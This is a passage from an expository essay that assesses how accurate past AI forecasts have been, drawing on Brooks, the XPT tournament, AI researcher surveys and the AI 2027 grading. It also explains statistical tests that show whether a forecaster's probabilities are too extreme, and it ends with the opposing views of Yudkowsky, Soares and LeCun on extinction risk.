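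Brooks also scores his own predictions. He argues that Waymo's taxis are not what companies promised in 2018, because remote staff can step in when a car gets stuck, so he claims credit for some predictions that an ordinary passenger would probably say had failed. But he dropped that objection when he scored the fifty-city prediction, and it still came out in his favour.

Brooks's main prediction about AI research is harder to score. He said that a widely accepted "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that the key paper for it already existed. Large language models fit the dates, and the paper behind them had appeared in June 2017. But Brooks admits that he had no idea it would be language models and was lucky with the year. One could also object that language models are a kind of deep learning, not something beyond it.

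### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The best evidence of forecasts that predicted AI progress would come later than it did is from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that the 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats or catastrophic risk in general. They forecast individually, then discussed and revised their forecasts in teams, and could earn rewards for accuracy and for persuasive reasoning. They made their last changes on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

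By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the results AI systems later achieved.

| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
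| The score reached on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, a reading test with long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected much slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off on all four questions. They gave AI about a 1 in 43 chance of winning an Olympiad gold by 2025. The errors were correlated because all four questions depended on how quickly language models would improve, so anyone who misjudged that in 2022 was likely to get every question wrong.

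The domain experts' forecasts of AI progress may have been more accurate than the superforecasters' because the experts were more hopeful about their own subject, rather than because they knew more about it. Specialists in climate technology also expected more progress in their field than the superforecasters did, but there it made their forecasts less accurate. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the domain experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and domain experts 0.60 million.

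Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, a gap like that between someone in the middle of the field and someone in the bottom 3%.

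Yet the individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. Part of the reason is that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, so the rules' overall performance does not mean they predicted the Olympiad result. Still, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, had drawn a similar lesson from five well-known cases, including Kurzweil's forecasts and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's criticism of AI. They concluded that experts are generally overconfident and that models do better than expert judgement.

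Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasts. That improvement is more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups, so combining the forecasts mattered much more than which group they came from. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat trend extrapolation.

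The Forecasting Research Institute had also hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose views on long-term danger to trust. It split the participants into four groups, from least to most accurate, and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, so neither people who worry about AI nor people who don't can claim that the better forecasters agree with them. The test was limited, though, because it used only 38 questions, many of them unrelated to AI.

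### What the tournament has not settled

More XPT questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. In the medians Hadshar reports, superforecasters put the chance at 1% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. AI experts put it at 9%, 46% and 87%, but only five of them answered. Another question was when a system will be able to pass a two-hour Turing test against determined questioners, along with three further tests of knowledge, programming and learning a video game. The median answer was 2046 among nine AI experts and 2060 among superforecasters.

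As the groups discussed their forecasts during the tournament, the spread of the superforecasters' dates for that system shrank by 38%, while the spread among the AI experts grew by 35%. With so few experts, one or two people changing their minds could have produced that increase.

In a survey after the tournament, at least some superforecasters and some AI experts made a more basic error by giving two probabilities that cannot both be right. The superforecasters' median chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year was 3.8% by 2070 but only 3% by 2100. The AI experts' medians were 15% by 2070 and 5% by 2100. Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so the chance for the later year cannot be lower. If every respondent had been consistent, the medians would have been too. The wording probably contributed, since the question about 2070 called the event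 "transformative AI" and the question about 2100 was only about growth. But the respondents had just spent months thinking about the long-term future.

### Milestones that AI researchers forecast in 2016

AI Impacts' first survey, in 2016, asked machine-learning researchers about dozens of specific tasks as well as human-level AI. About six years later, Patrick Levermore checked 32 of the tasks in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (2023). The researchers' answers implied that AI would have managed about nine of them, and he judged that it had managed ten. He thought the true number could be anywhere from 7 to 15, because a task counted if a leading laboratory could do it within a year of trying, and laboratories don't publish everything.

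Levermore also calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. The researchers scored 0.19. When he lengthened all their timelines by half, or shortened them by the same factor, the score worsened to 0.26 or 0.27. After publishing the analysis, he changed his verdict on two tasks, which worsened the researchers' original score to 0.21. That is only modestly better than saying 50% every time, though he had rounded down their probabilities, which probably made them look worse than they were.

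AI progressed faster than the researchers expected at writing text and computer code, and more slowly at playing games and controlling robots. These errors roughly cancelled out, so the total was close to right.

Later surveys make the researchers look less well informed. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by 2022 and 2023 the forecasts for 15 of the 18 tasks carried over from 2016 had moved later, and three had moved earlier. Over the same years, the forecast date for machines that can do every task moved from 2061 to 2047, which is odd when most of the individual tasks were expected to take longer.

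A possible reason is that many respondents, despite having published at leading conferences, did not know what existing systems could do. The survey team kept every old task on the list, even those AI could already do. One commenter on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* complained that researchers in 2022 had forecast about five years for several tasks that ChatGPT could do within months, and for at least one that AI could clearly do already.

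### Forecasts for a single year

People who follow AI progress closely can do much better over short periods. In late 2024 and early 2025, the AI Digest website asked 421 people to forecast AI progress by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes them as mostly junior, with early timelines. Half expected that machines would be able to do every task by 2030.

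| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
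| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers and technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact. Some forecasters had help, because while the survey was open OpenAI announced its o3 model, which already scored 24% on FrontierMath. The group overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. It forecast a score of 88%, slightly higher than the 87% of problems that at least one of the models Epoch AI had tested could solve.

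The group predicted more than three times the actual level of public concern about technology, but only about half the actual revenue. The survey's starting revenue figure was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the three companies were at about $6.4 billion by the end of that year. But even a forecaster who knew this and expected revenue to triple would have predicted only $19.2 billion.

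Forecasters who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than other forecasters did, but were no more accurate. We therefore learned little from a year of benchmark results about which camp is right. Much of their disagreement is about what a high score means. Someone can expect AI to pass every test and still think that replacing human workers will take decades.

### Results from the LEAP panel

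The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel started in 2025, so most of its forecasts are still open. The first clear result showed that the experts had badly underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. In late 2025 the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% shortly after the survey closed, about five years ahead of the median forecast.

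However, one reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so each is worth almost seven percentage points. At the time of the survey, the four best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. A forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts were too pessimistic, but an error of three problems sounds less dramatic than one of five years. The most optimistic quarter of superforecasters came much closer, expecting at least 60% by 2030.

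Progress on METR's benchmark has also been quick. The benchmark measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, based on how long they take a human expert. The Forecasting Research Institute put the best result at 1.5 hours when its survey opened on 20 April 2026. On 8 May, METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. This already exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year (3 hours) and was close to the median forecasts of experts (3.4 hours) and superforecasters (3.5 hours). The survey stayed open for three more days, so a few panelists could have seen the result before answering.

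### The authors' grading of *AI 2027*

The group behind *AI 2027* published numerical forecasts that anyone could check within a year, which believers in early AGI seldom do. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimates that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in the scenario. Giving all 15 predictions equal weight produces a higher mean of 75%, because seven of them were about computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. The group preferred the lower figure because it considers computing power a less central measure of progress.

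The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5%, a gain less than a fifth as large as predicted. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than in the scenario, but its annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. In a later comment at Second Thoughts, someone who appears to be one of the graders says that revenue has since risen further above the prediction.

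Progress on METR's time horizons ran at 66% of the predicted pace when measured against the group's published graph, which contained an error. It ran at 104% when measured against a central curve from the group's model that reaches superhuman coding in March 2027. The published graph is the fairer standard for what the group told the public, since readers in April 2025 saw only that graph, but the comparison with the model's curve is more useful for judging the model.

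The AI Futures Project was furthest off on how much AI speeds up AI research. It now thinks the speed-up at the end of 2025 was about what it had assumed for the start of that year. In a reply to a reader, the group explains that its first estimate predated a randomized trial by METR, in which open-source developers took longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools. The error therefore came partly from overestimating how useful AI already was.

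The authors judged most of their descriptive predictions to be on schedule, but some of these were easy to satisfy. For example, they predicted that developers would update models frequently, but a reader objected that they had never defined "frequently". They overestimated the leading company's lead over its competitors, which was 3 to 9 months in the scenario and which they now estimate at 0 to 2 months. The scenario's political storyline mostly takes place later, so the grading hardly covers it.

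The authors considered 2027 the most likely year, and Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, that the scenario's timeline was also close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By the time they published it, their medians had moved later. Progress at 65% of the scenario's pace is therefore a noticeable miss compared with Kokotajlo's original median, and a smaller one compared with his median at publication. At that pace, the scenario's leap from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029 instead of during 2027. The authors also expect computing power and research staff to grow more slowly, which moves the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

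The AI Futures Project's wider record is better than that of most forecasters. Its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of its staff ranked 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413 in the AI Digest survey. All three had agreed to share their names, however, and anyone who did badly had less reason to agree. Their worst forecasts overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified or RE-Bench.

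In 2021, Kokotajlo had also published a forecast called *What 2026 Looks Like*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by one of his co-authors, says that he got almost everything right. It lists a few exceptions. AI beat humans at the board game Diplomacy in late 2022, not in 2025 as he had predicted, and the United States restricted chip exports to China about 18 months earlier than he expected. The increase in AI propaganda that he forecast did not happen.

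### Which forecasts come too early and which too late

Since 2022, forecasters have more often underestimated AI on written tests and overestimated how soon machines will work in streets and homes. Even Brooks, whom readers considered a pessimist, was too hopeful about some physical technologies, and the researchers of 2016 expected too much from robots. Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 prediction that AI would soon make radiologists unnecessary was also premature. Brooks thinks people forecast badly because they assume that new research ideas, hype, large-scale deployment and economic change all move at the same speed.

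Revenue doesn't fit this pattern well. The 2025 figure was about twice what even a group with very early timelines had predicted, though revenue depends on millions of people and firms deciding to pay for AI, which sounds like a change that would take longer than enthusiasts expect. Software that customers can buy online may spread much faster than machines that need safety permits, factories and maintenance crews.

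The direction of error has also changed over time, so no standard correction works for all forecasts. The best-known forecasters of the 1960s were decades too early, the researchers of 2016 were roughly right for the first six years, and the XPT participants of 2022 were much too late on AI. Adding years to every forecast because of Simon's error would have made the XPT forecasts worse. Adjusting every forecast in the other direction because of the Olympiad would have made the SWE-bench forecast in *AI 2027* even less accurate.

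Benchmark forecasts are the easiest to score, so they dominate the recent record, but they leave out much of what people want to know about AGI. Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench problems give quick feedback and seldom require work on several tasks at once, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code. The AI Digest forecasters predicted the RE-Bench score almost exactly, but over the same year *AI 2027* had to revise its estimate of how much AI was speeding up real research. The evidence available for that revision was one trial that found a slowdown and a survey in which Anthropic's technical staff typically reported coding twice as fast.

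## How to test whether a forecaster's probabilities are too extreme

The superforecasters who gave AI a 2.3% chance of an Olympiad gold medal look overconfident now that it has won one, but a single surprise could just be bad luck. To tell bad luck from bad judgement, we need a way to score probabilities and usually many forecasts whose outcomes we know. Some tests, however, can find problems before the outcomes are known.

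### What exaggeration costs

Two common ways to score a forecast are the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, and the logarithmic score, or log score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. For both, zero is perfect and lower is better. Someone who gives an event a 99% chance gets a log score of 0.01 if it happens and 4.6 if it doesn't. Someone who gives it a 100% chance gets an infinite log score if it doesn't happen. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities*, compares this to a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong outcome and goes bankrupt.

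Under both scores, forecasters get the best expected result by stating the probability they believe. The scores differ in how heavily they penalize exaggeration. Suppose events of some kind happen 90% of the time. Four forecasters can't tell these events apart, so each uses a single probability for all of them.

| Probability stated | Expected Brier score | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.69 |
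| 90% | 0.090 | 0.33 |
| 99% | 0.098 | 0.47 |
| 99.9% | 0.100 | 0.69 |

Suppose a forecaster says 99% every time but is right only 90% of the time. Her Brier score is only 0.008 worse than if she had said 90%, but her log score is more than 40% worse. If she had said 99.9%, her log score would be about as bad as if she had said 50% every time, while her Brier score would hardly change. A good Brier score is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster who says 99% shouldn't have said 90%.

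Too much caution also worsens a forecaster's scores. If events happen 99% of the time and he says 90%, his Brier score is again 0.008 worse than it could be, and his log score is 0.07 worse, about half the penalty for the opposite mistake. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasting tools, found this problem in an agent running on Anthropic's Opus 4.6 model. Human forecasters audited 130 of the agent's worst forecasts. In some of them, the agent had done good research and found the right precedent, but gave a probability that contradicted its analysis because the conclusion seemed too extreme. Forecasters have an old saying that "things don't happen", and following it often helps, but in this case it made the scores worse.

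### Why extreme probabilities can be right

A forecaster who keeps saying 95% and 5% may be overconfident, or may be good at telling which events will happen. Suppose four people each forecast the same 200 claims, half of which come true.

| Forecaster | Probabilities stated | Share that came true | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | 50% for every claim | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
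| Farid | 95% for half, 5% for half | 95% and 5% | 0 | 0.2025 | 0.0475 |
| Greta | 95% for half, 5% for half | 70% and 30% | 0.0625 | 0.04 | 0.2725 |
| Hugo | 70% for half, 30% for half | 70% and 30% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

Farid and Greta stated equally extreme probabilities, but Farid has by far the best score and Greta has the worst. Nobody could have used their forecasts alone to tell which of them was more accurate. Greta would have scored better by saying 50% every time, even though she knows more than Eva.

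The two middle columns come from a standard way of splitting the Brier score, which the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

If a share f of the claims to which a forecaster gave probability p came true, the average Brier score for those claims is f(1 − p)² + (1 − f)p². *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) shows that this equals (p − f)² + f(1 − f). The average of (p − f)² over all the forecaster's claims is the calibration error. If b is the share of all claims that came true, the average of f(1 − f) equals the uncertainty, b(1 − b), minus the discrimination, which is the average of (f − b)². Discrimination is large when the forecaster sorts likely events from unlikely ones.

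Greta and Hugo discriminate equally well and differ only in how extreme their probabilities are. Replacing each of Greta's probabilities with the share of claims at that probability that came true would give her Hugo's score. Siegert shows in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* that this improvement (0.0625 for Greta) always equals the calibration error. A forecaster scores better than always predicting the base rate only if discrimination is larger than calibration error, which is the standard for a "useful" forecast in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013). Farid and Hugo meet this standard, but Greta does not.

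The Brier score's uncertainty term depends only on the questions. It is 0.25 if half the events happen and 0.09 if one in ten does, so a forecaster can get a lower score by choosing easier questions. A sceptic who collects 50 wild promises by technology companies and gives each a 2% chance will score about 0.02 if one comes true, without knowing anything about the technology. MacKay concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores from tournaments with different questions.

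The base rate is also too easy to beat when there is a clear trend. In Siegert's example, forecasts of European summer temperatures had an average error score of 0.138, compared with 0.22 for the long-run average and 0.18 for a simple forecast based on the previous year's temperature. Measuring the forecasts against the simple forecast instead of the long-run average cuts their improvement roughly in half. AI benchmark scores have a much steeper trend than summer temperatures, so anyone who claims skill at forecasting them should at least beat a line drawn through recent results.

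### How many resolved forecasts it takes

Suppose a forecaster made 20 unrelated claims with 95% confidence and four turned out false. If she were calibrated, we would expect one false claim, and the chance of four or more would be about 1.6%, so overconfidence is a much better explanation than bad luck. Three false claims would be suspicious but not conclusive, because a calibrated forecaster would make three or more about 7.5% of the time.

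Twenty claims are too few to detect most overconfident forecasters. If a forecaster's 95% claims come true only 85% of the time, she is wrong three times as often as she says, but she has only about a 35% chance of failing the test by missing four or more out of 20. Calibrated forecasters can also fail by chance. If a journalist tests 100 of them, one or two will probably fail, and the journalist will write about those.

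It takes many forecasts to show that someone's near-certainty is justified. A person who is wrong 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of making 300 forecasts without a miss. We therefore need about 300 forecasts made at 99%, all of them correct, before we can say with the usual 95% confidence that the error rate is under 1%. With one miss, we need about 470. Showing that the error rate is below 5% takes 59 correct forecasts in a row. Hardly anyone who makes public predictions about AI has a record that long at one level of confidence.

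Near-certain forecasts are much easier to discredit than less confident ones. A calibrated forecaster who makes ten unrelated claims at 99% confidence has only a 0.4% chance of getting two or more wrong.

It is also hard to tell which of two forecasters is better. MacKay calculates that over 100 questions, a person whose probabilities are ten percentage points off still has a 16% chance of outscoring someone who knows the true probabilities. Over 400 questions, the chance is 2%. MacKay himself won his mathematics department's first World Cup forecasting tournament by 0.002 points, ahead of his head of department, who had worked out his probabilities from bookmakers' odds. MacKay thinks a winner needs a margin of about 0.02 before we can be almost certain that he is the best forecaster, so he concludes that his own win was probably luck.

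### Twenty claims from one theory

These calculations assume that the claims are unrelated, which is rarely true of predictions about AI. A forecaster may predict that language models will fail a dozen different tests because he believes they cannot reason, or predict a dozen new records because he believes current trends will continue. If the underlying belief is wrong, most of the predictions will probably fail together.

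Suppose a forecaster bases 20 claims on a theory that has a 90% chance of being right. If the theory is right, all 20 claims will come true, and if it is wrong, each has an even chance. Each claim then has a 95% chance of coming true, so she is calibrated when she says 95%. But she has about a 10% chance of missing four or more, compared with 1.6% if the claims were independent. Four or more misses are therefore weaker evidence of overconfidence when the claims depend on the same theory.

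A group of n related observations is worth n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones, where r is the correlation between any two of them. In this example r is about 0.47, so her 20 claims give as much information about her hit rate as two independent claims would. This applies even when all the claims come true, so 20 correct predictions from one theory are a much less impressive record than they seem, whether the theory is about the limits of language models or the power of larger computers.

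Forecasters can improve their chances of winning a competition by gambling on one outcome that affects many questions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes someone in 2023 who is forecasting American politics in 2025 and thinks both presidential candidates are equally likely to win. The best way to come first may be to pick a winner and make every other forecast as if that candidate had won. Half the time, this will produce an excellent score on dozens of questions, and half the time a terrible one. The top scorer will often be someone who gambled this way, and a calibrated forecaster will have little chance of beating them.

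Counting the separate reasons behind a forecaster's predictions is a better way to judge their record than counting the predictions. By that measure, the superforecasters' four errors about AI in 2022 were closer to one large mistake than to four small ones.

### Opposed certainties

Some groups disagree so strongly that we can tell many of their members will be badly wrong. Suppose 100 people forecast whether AGI, on an agreed definition, will exist by 2035. Half say 95% and half say 5%. If AGI exists by then, 50 people will have a Brier score of 0.0025 and 50 will have 0.9025. If it doesn't, the two halves swap scores. Either way, the group's mean score is 0.4525, far worse than the 0.25 they would get if everyone said 50%.

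The average of their probabilities is 50%, which scores 0.25 whatever happens. The remaining 0.2025 comes from how far each person is from that average. MacKay explains that when a group's members disagree, their average forecast always scores better than they do on average. Here the gap is as wide as the one between Farid and a person who knows nothing.

One split between confident forecasters does not prove that anyone was unreasonable, because one camp could have excellent evidence and the other could have had bad luck. But people who are all calibrated at 95% will be right 95% of the time on average across many questions, and only half of them can be right on a question that splits them evenly. They can split evenly on at most one question in ten. If two camps keep taking opposite sides at 95%, at least one of them must be overconfident. The test cannot identify which, so people in either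 camp need a better reason for confidence than feeling sure, since the other camp feels sure too.

The camps don't have to be the same size. If the smaller camp makes up more than 27.5% of the group, the group will do worse than someone who always says 50%, whichever camp is right. Below that, the result depends on which camp is right.

AI researchers don't clearly fail this test. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, a quarter of respondents were nearly certain that human-level AI would not arrive by 2048, but a probability of only 60% was enough to place a respondent in the most optimistic quarter. If human-level AI does not arrive by then, the group's mean score could still be quite good.

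### Carlini's survey of 90% ranges

Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist known for his work on machine learning security, found something similar when he asked people for ranges. In November 2024, he invited readers of *You should forecast the future of AI* (Carlini, 2024) to answer about 30 questions on what AI would be like in 2027 and 2030. About half were yes-or-no questions that called for a probability. The rest called for a range that readers were 90% sure would contain the answer. The questions included whether people would be able to buy a robot that does the laundry and how much the leading AI companies would be worth.

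Carlini published the distribution of answers in February 2025, long before he could grade them. One question was what percentage of participants the best AI system would beat in a well-known programming contest. People answered with a range, which could be as wide as 0% to 100% if they were unsure. In *AI forecasting retrospective* (2025), he points out that the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that "at most half of people can be right", whatever the result.

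If the readers' ranges were calibrated, about 90% of them would contain the true answer on average. There could still be questions on which at most half the ranges can be right, but no more than one in five. Carlini reports that the readers were consistently overconfident across the questions, so bad luck is not a plausible explanation. He thinks the problem affects both people who expect AI to put everyone out of work and people who dismiss it as a fad.

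His respondents were volunteers who read his website, and some of them probably answered quickly. People may also choose narrow ranges because "somewhere between 0% and 100%" sounds like a refusal to answer. If so, the overconfidence still matters, because public forecasters have the same reason to sound informative. A commentator who says that AGI will arrive "between 2028 and 2031" may be giving a range that sounds useful instead of one that is 90% likely to be right.

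### Forecasts that move too much

How a forecaster's probabilities change over time can also show whether they are too extreme. If you expect to be more confident next month, you should already be more confident today. Your probability may go up or down, but the average of all the values it might take next month should equal the one you have now. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (2019), by the economists Augenblick and Rabin, turns this into a test that doesn't require knowing the outcome or what evidence the forecaster saw.

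A forecaster's movement is the sum of the squared changes in their probability. Their uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is their current probability, so it is 0.25 at 50% and zero when they are certain. For a rational forecaster, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty, so one who changes their mind a lot should, on average, end up more certain than they started.

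To prove this, suppose the probability moves from p to q. The movement is (q − p)² and the fall in uncertainty is p(1 − p) − q(1 − q). Subtracting the second from the first gives (2p − 1)(p − q). When the forecaster states p, the expected value of q is p, so the expected value of this difference is zero. The same is true of every later step and therefore of their sum. Once everyone knows the outcome, no uncertainty is left, so the expected movement over the whole life of a question is p(1 − p), where p is the first probability.

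For example, the chance of getting two heads in two coin tosses starts at 25%, so the expected movement is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. If the first coin lands tails, the probability falls to zero and the movement is 0.0625. If it lands heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 0.3125. The average of 0.0625 and 0.3125 is 0.1875, which matches the expected movement.

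A forecaster might give AGI by 2030 a 90% chance, drop to 50% after a disappointing model and return to 90% after an impressive one. Her movement is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32, while her uncertainty is back at its initial 0.09. She has already moved more than three and a half times as much as we would expect over the whole life of the question.

A rational forecaster could go from 90% to 50% and back to 90% once. If she is right to say 90%, she has at most a 20% chance of falling to 50%, because half of those cases will end without AGI, which accounts for her full 10% chance of being wrong. From 50%, she has at most a five in nine chance of getting back to 90%, so the full swing has at most an 11% chance. Two such swings have at most a 1.2% chance, so seeing them would be strong evidence against her if we had decided in advance to look for exactly this pattern.

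We usually notice a strange pattern only after it has appeared, so we need a limit that covers every possible pattern. Augenblick and Rabin show that if a rational person starts at 90%, the chance that their total movement exceeds 1.64 is at most 5%. Our forecaster would need six full swings to exceed that limit. The limit is very conservative because it allows for the worst case, and the test works much better when it combines many questions or many people.

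Augenblick and Rabin applied this test to 3,408 people who had forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Their probabilities moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. Excess movement seems to be a personal trait, since among people who made an above-average number of forecasts, it had a correlation of 0.71 between the first and second halves of a year. The organizers paid the forecasters for taking part but not for accuracy, which may have made some careless. On Betfair, a large betting market where people risk their own money, movement exceeded the fall in uncertainty by only about 5%.

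People can revise their forecasts too much because they overreact to news or because they forget what they already knew. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) finds that people tend to overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Most AI news, such as a benchmark result or product launch, is probably weak evidence about when AGI will arrive, so people who revise their forecasts after every new model are likely to revise them too much.

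The test is much less useful against people who never change their minds. Someone who says 99% every year for a decade shows no movement, and Augenblick and Rabin show that too little movement isn't grounds for rejecting a single series of forecasts. Even a person who ignores evidence can pass, because their forecasts look the same as those of a rational person who never saw it. The test can catch a commentator whose forecasts swing back and forth, but we can't judge a stubborn one until the outcome is known or they have made many other forecasts.

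The test also requires repeated probabilities for the same event, and many AI forecasters publish median dates instead. When Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder forward by more than a year in April, nobody could tell from the dates alone whether that was too much. A one-year shift is large for someone who is sure of the date to within two years, but small for someone whose 80% interval covers decades. Augenblick and Rabin prove a similar point about expected values, which can rationally move by any amount if the possible outcomes are far enough apart.

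### Judging one public figure

Most public figures have made only a few clear predictions that have resolved, and often they gave no probabilities. Carlini complains that confident people make claims like "AIs can never reason", which nobody can refute, instead of testable ones like "AI will never beat a human at Go". We can't score a claim that has no probability, date or definition.

Suppose that Amodei's "almost certainly" by 2030 and Marcus's "not in Trump's second term" both meant 97%. Suppose also that, for either man, we think it equally likely that he is calibrated or that he is right only 70% of the time when he is this sure. If his prediction comes true, the chance that he is calibrated rises only to 58%, so we should hardly change our minds. If it turns out false, the chance falls to 9%, so we should be much more doubtful of his calibration.

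Amodei's and Marcus's claims don't contradict each other, though they may look like opposed certainties. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so both men would be right if AGI arrived later that year. They also don't share a definition. To use the test, we would need both men's probabilities for the same event by the same date. For the movement test, each would also have to update that probability many times.

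We can still check whether one person's probabilities are consistent with each other. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Karvetski, the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has studied forecasts covering up to 25 years, and colleagues describe how risk accumulates. If an event has a 1% chance of happening each year, independent of other years, it has a 63.4% chance of happening within a century. Some people add the yearly chances and get 100%, while others average them and get 1%.

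A sceptic who gives AGI a 1% chance each year is giving it a 26% chance over 30 years, so he can't also be nearly certain that it won't happen in that time. If he means a 1% chance over the whole 30 years, the yearly chance must average about 1 in 3,000. He may have good reasons for a number that low. But if he gives 1% for both each year and the whole period, at least one of those probabilities is wrong, though the inconsistency doesn't show which.

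Even forecasters who publish clear predictions give us little evidence for testing their probabilities. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), an AI forecaster scored ten predictions for 2026 five months early. The forecaster went back to the list after concluding that one prediction, that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal, had clearly failed. On closer inspection, the result was more ambiguous.

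That one judgement could decide a test of ten predictions. If someone made ten unrelated predictions at 95% each, two or more misses would have a 9% chance of occurring by luck, but three or more would have only a 1% chance. Scoring early can also make a forecaster look too cautious about AI, because a prediction that AI won't do something can fail at any time but can't come true until the year is over.

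## Arguments for and against near-certain forecasts

Nobody can score a forecast that AI will kill everyone, or that it never could, in time for the score to be useful, so we have to judge people who are nearly certain about such things mainly by their arguments. It matters whether they are certain about when powerful AI will arrive or what it will do, because someone can be sure of one and not the other.

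### Who is nearly certain, and of what

Eliezer Yudkowsky did as much as anyone to develop and popularise the worry that AI could wipe out humanity. He and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think the current path to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) will kill everyone, according to 80,000 Hours in *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* (2026).

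Yudkowsky and Soares are much less certain about the date. In *If anyone builds it, everyone dies* (2025), they give a timescale of years or decades. In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, on the book's website, they call the date a "hard call" and compare themselves to the physicist Leo Szilard, who warned the US government about nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not have told it that the first bomb would be ready in six years.

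The title of their book is also conditional. Someone who accepted it completely, but gave governments an even chance of preventing superintelligence, would put the chance of extinction at about 50%. Yudkowsky has gone further. In 2022 he was publicly saying that AI with the wrong goals had a virtually 100% chance of killing everyone, according to Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022).

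Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, is about as confident in the other direction. In 2023 he dismissed the idea of an AI takeover as "a projection of human nature on machines" (Digital Trends, *AI pioneer says fears of existential threat are overblown*). He still isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). On 12 October 2026 he told an audience in Seoul that AI improves gradually in many areas, so a superhuman AI cannot suddenly appear and rule over people (Park, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"*).

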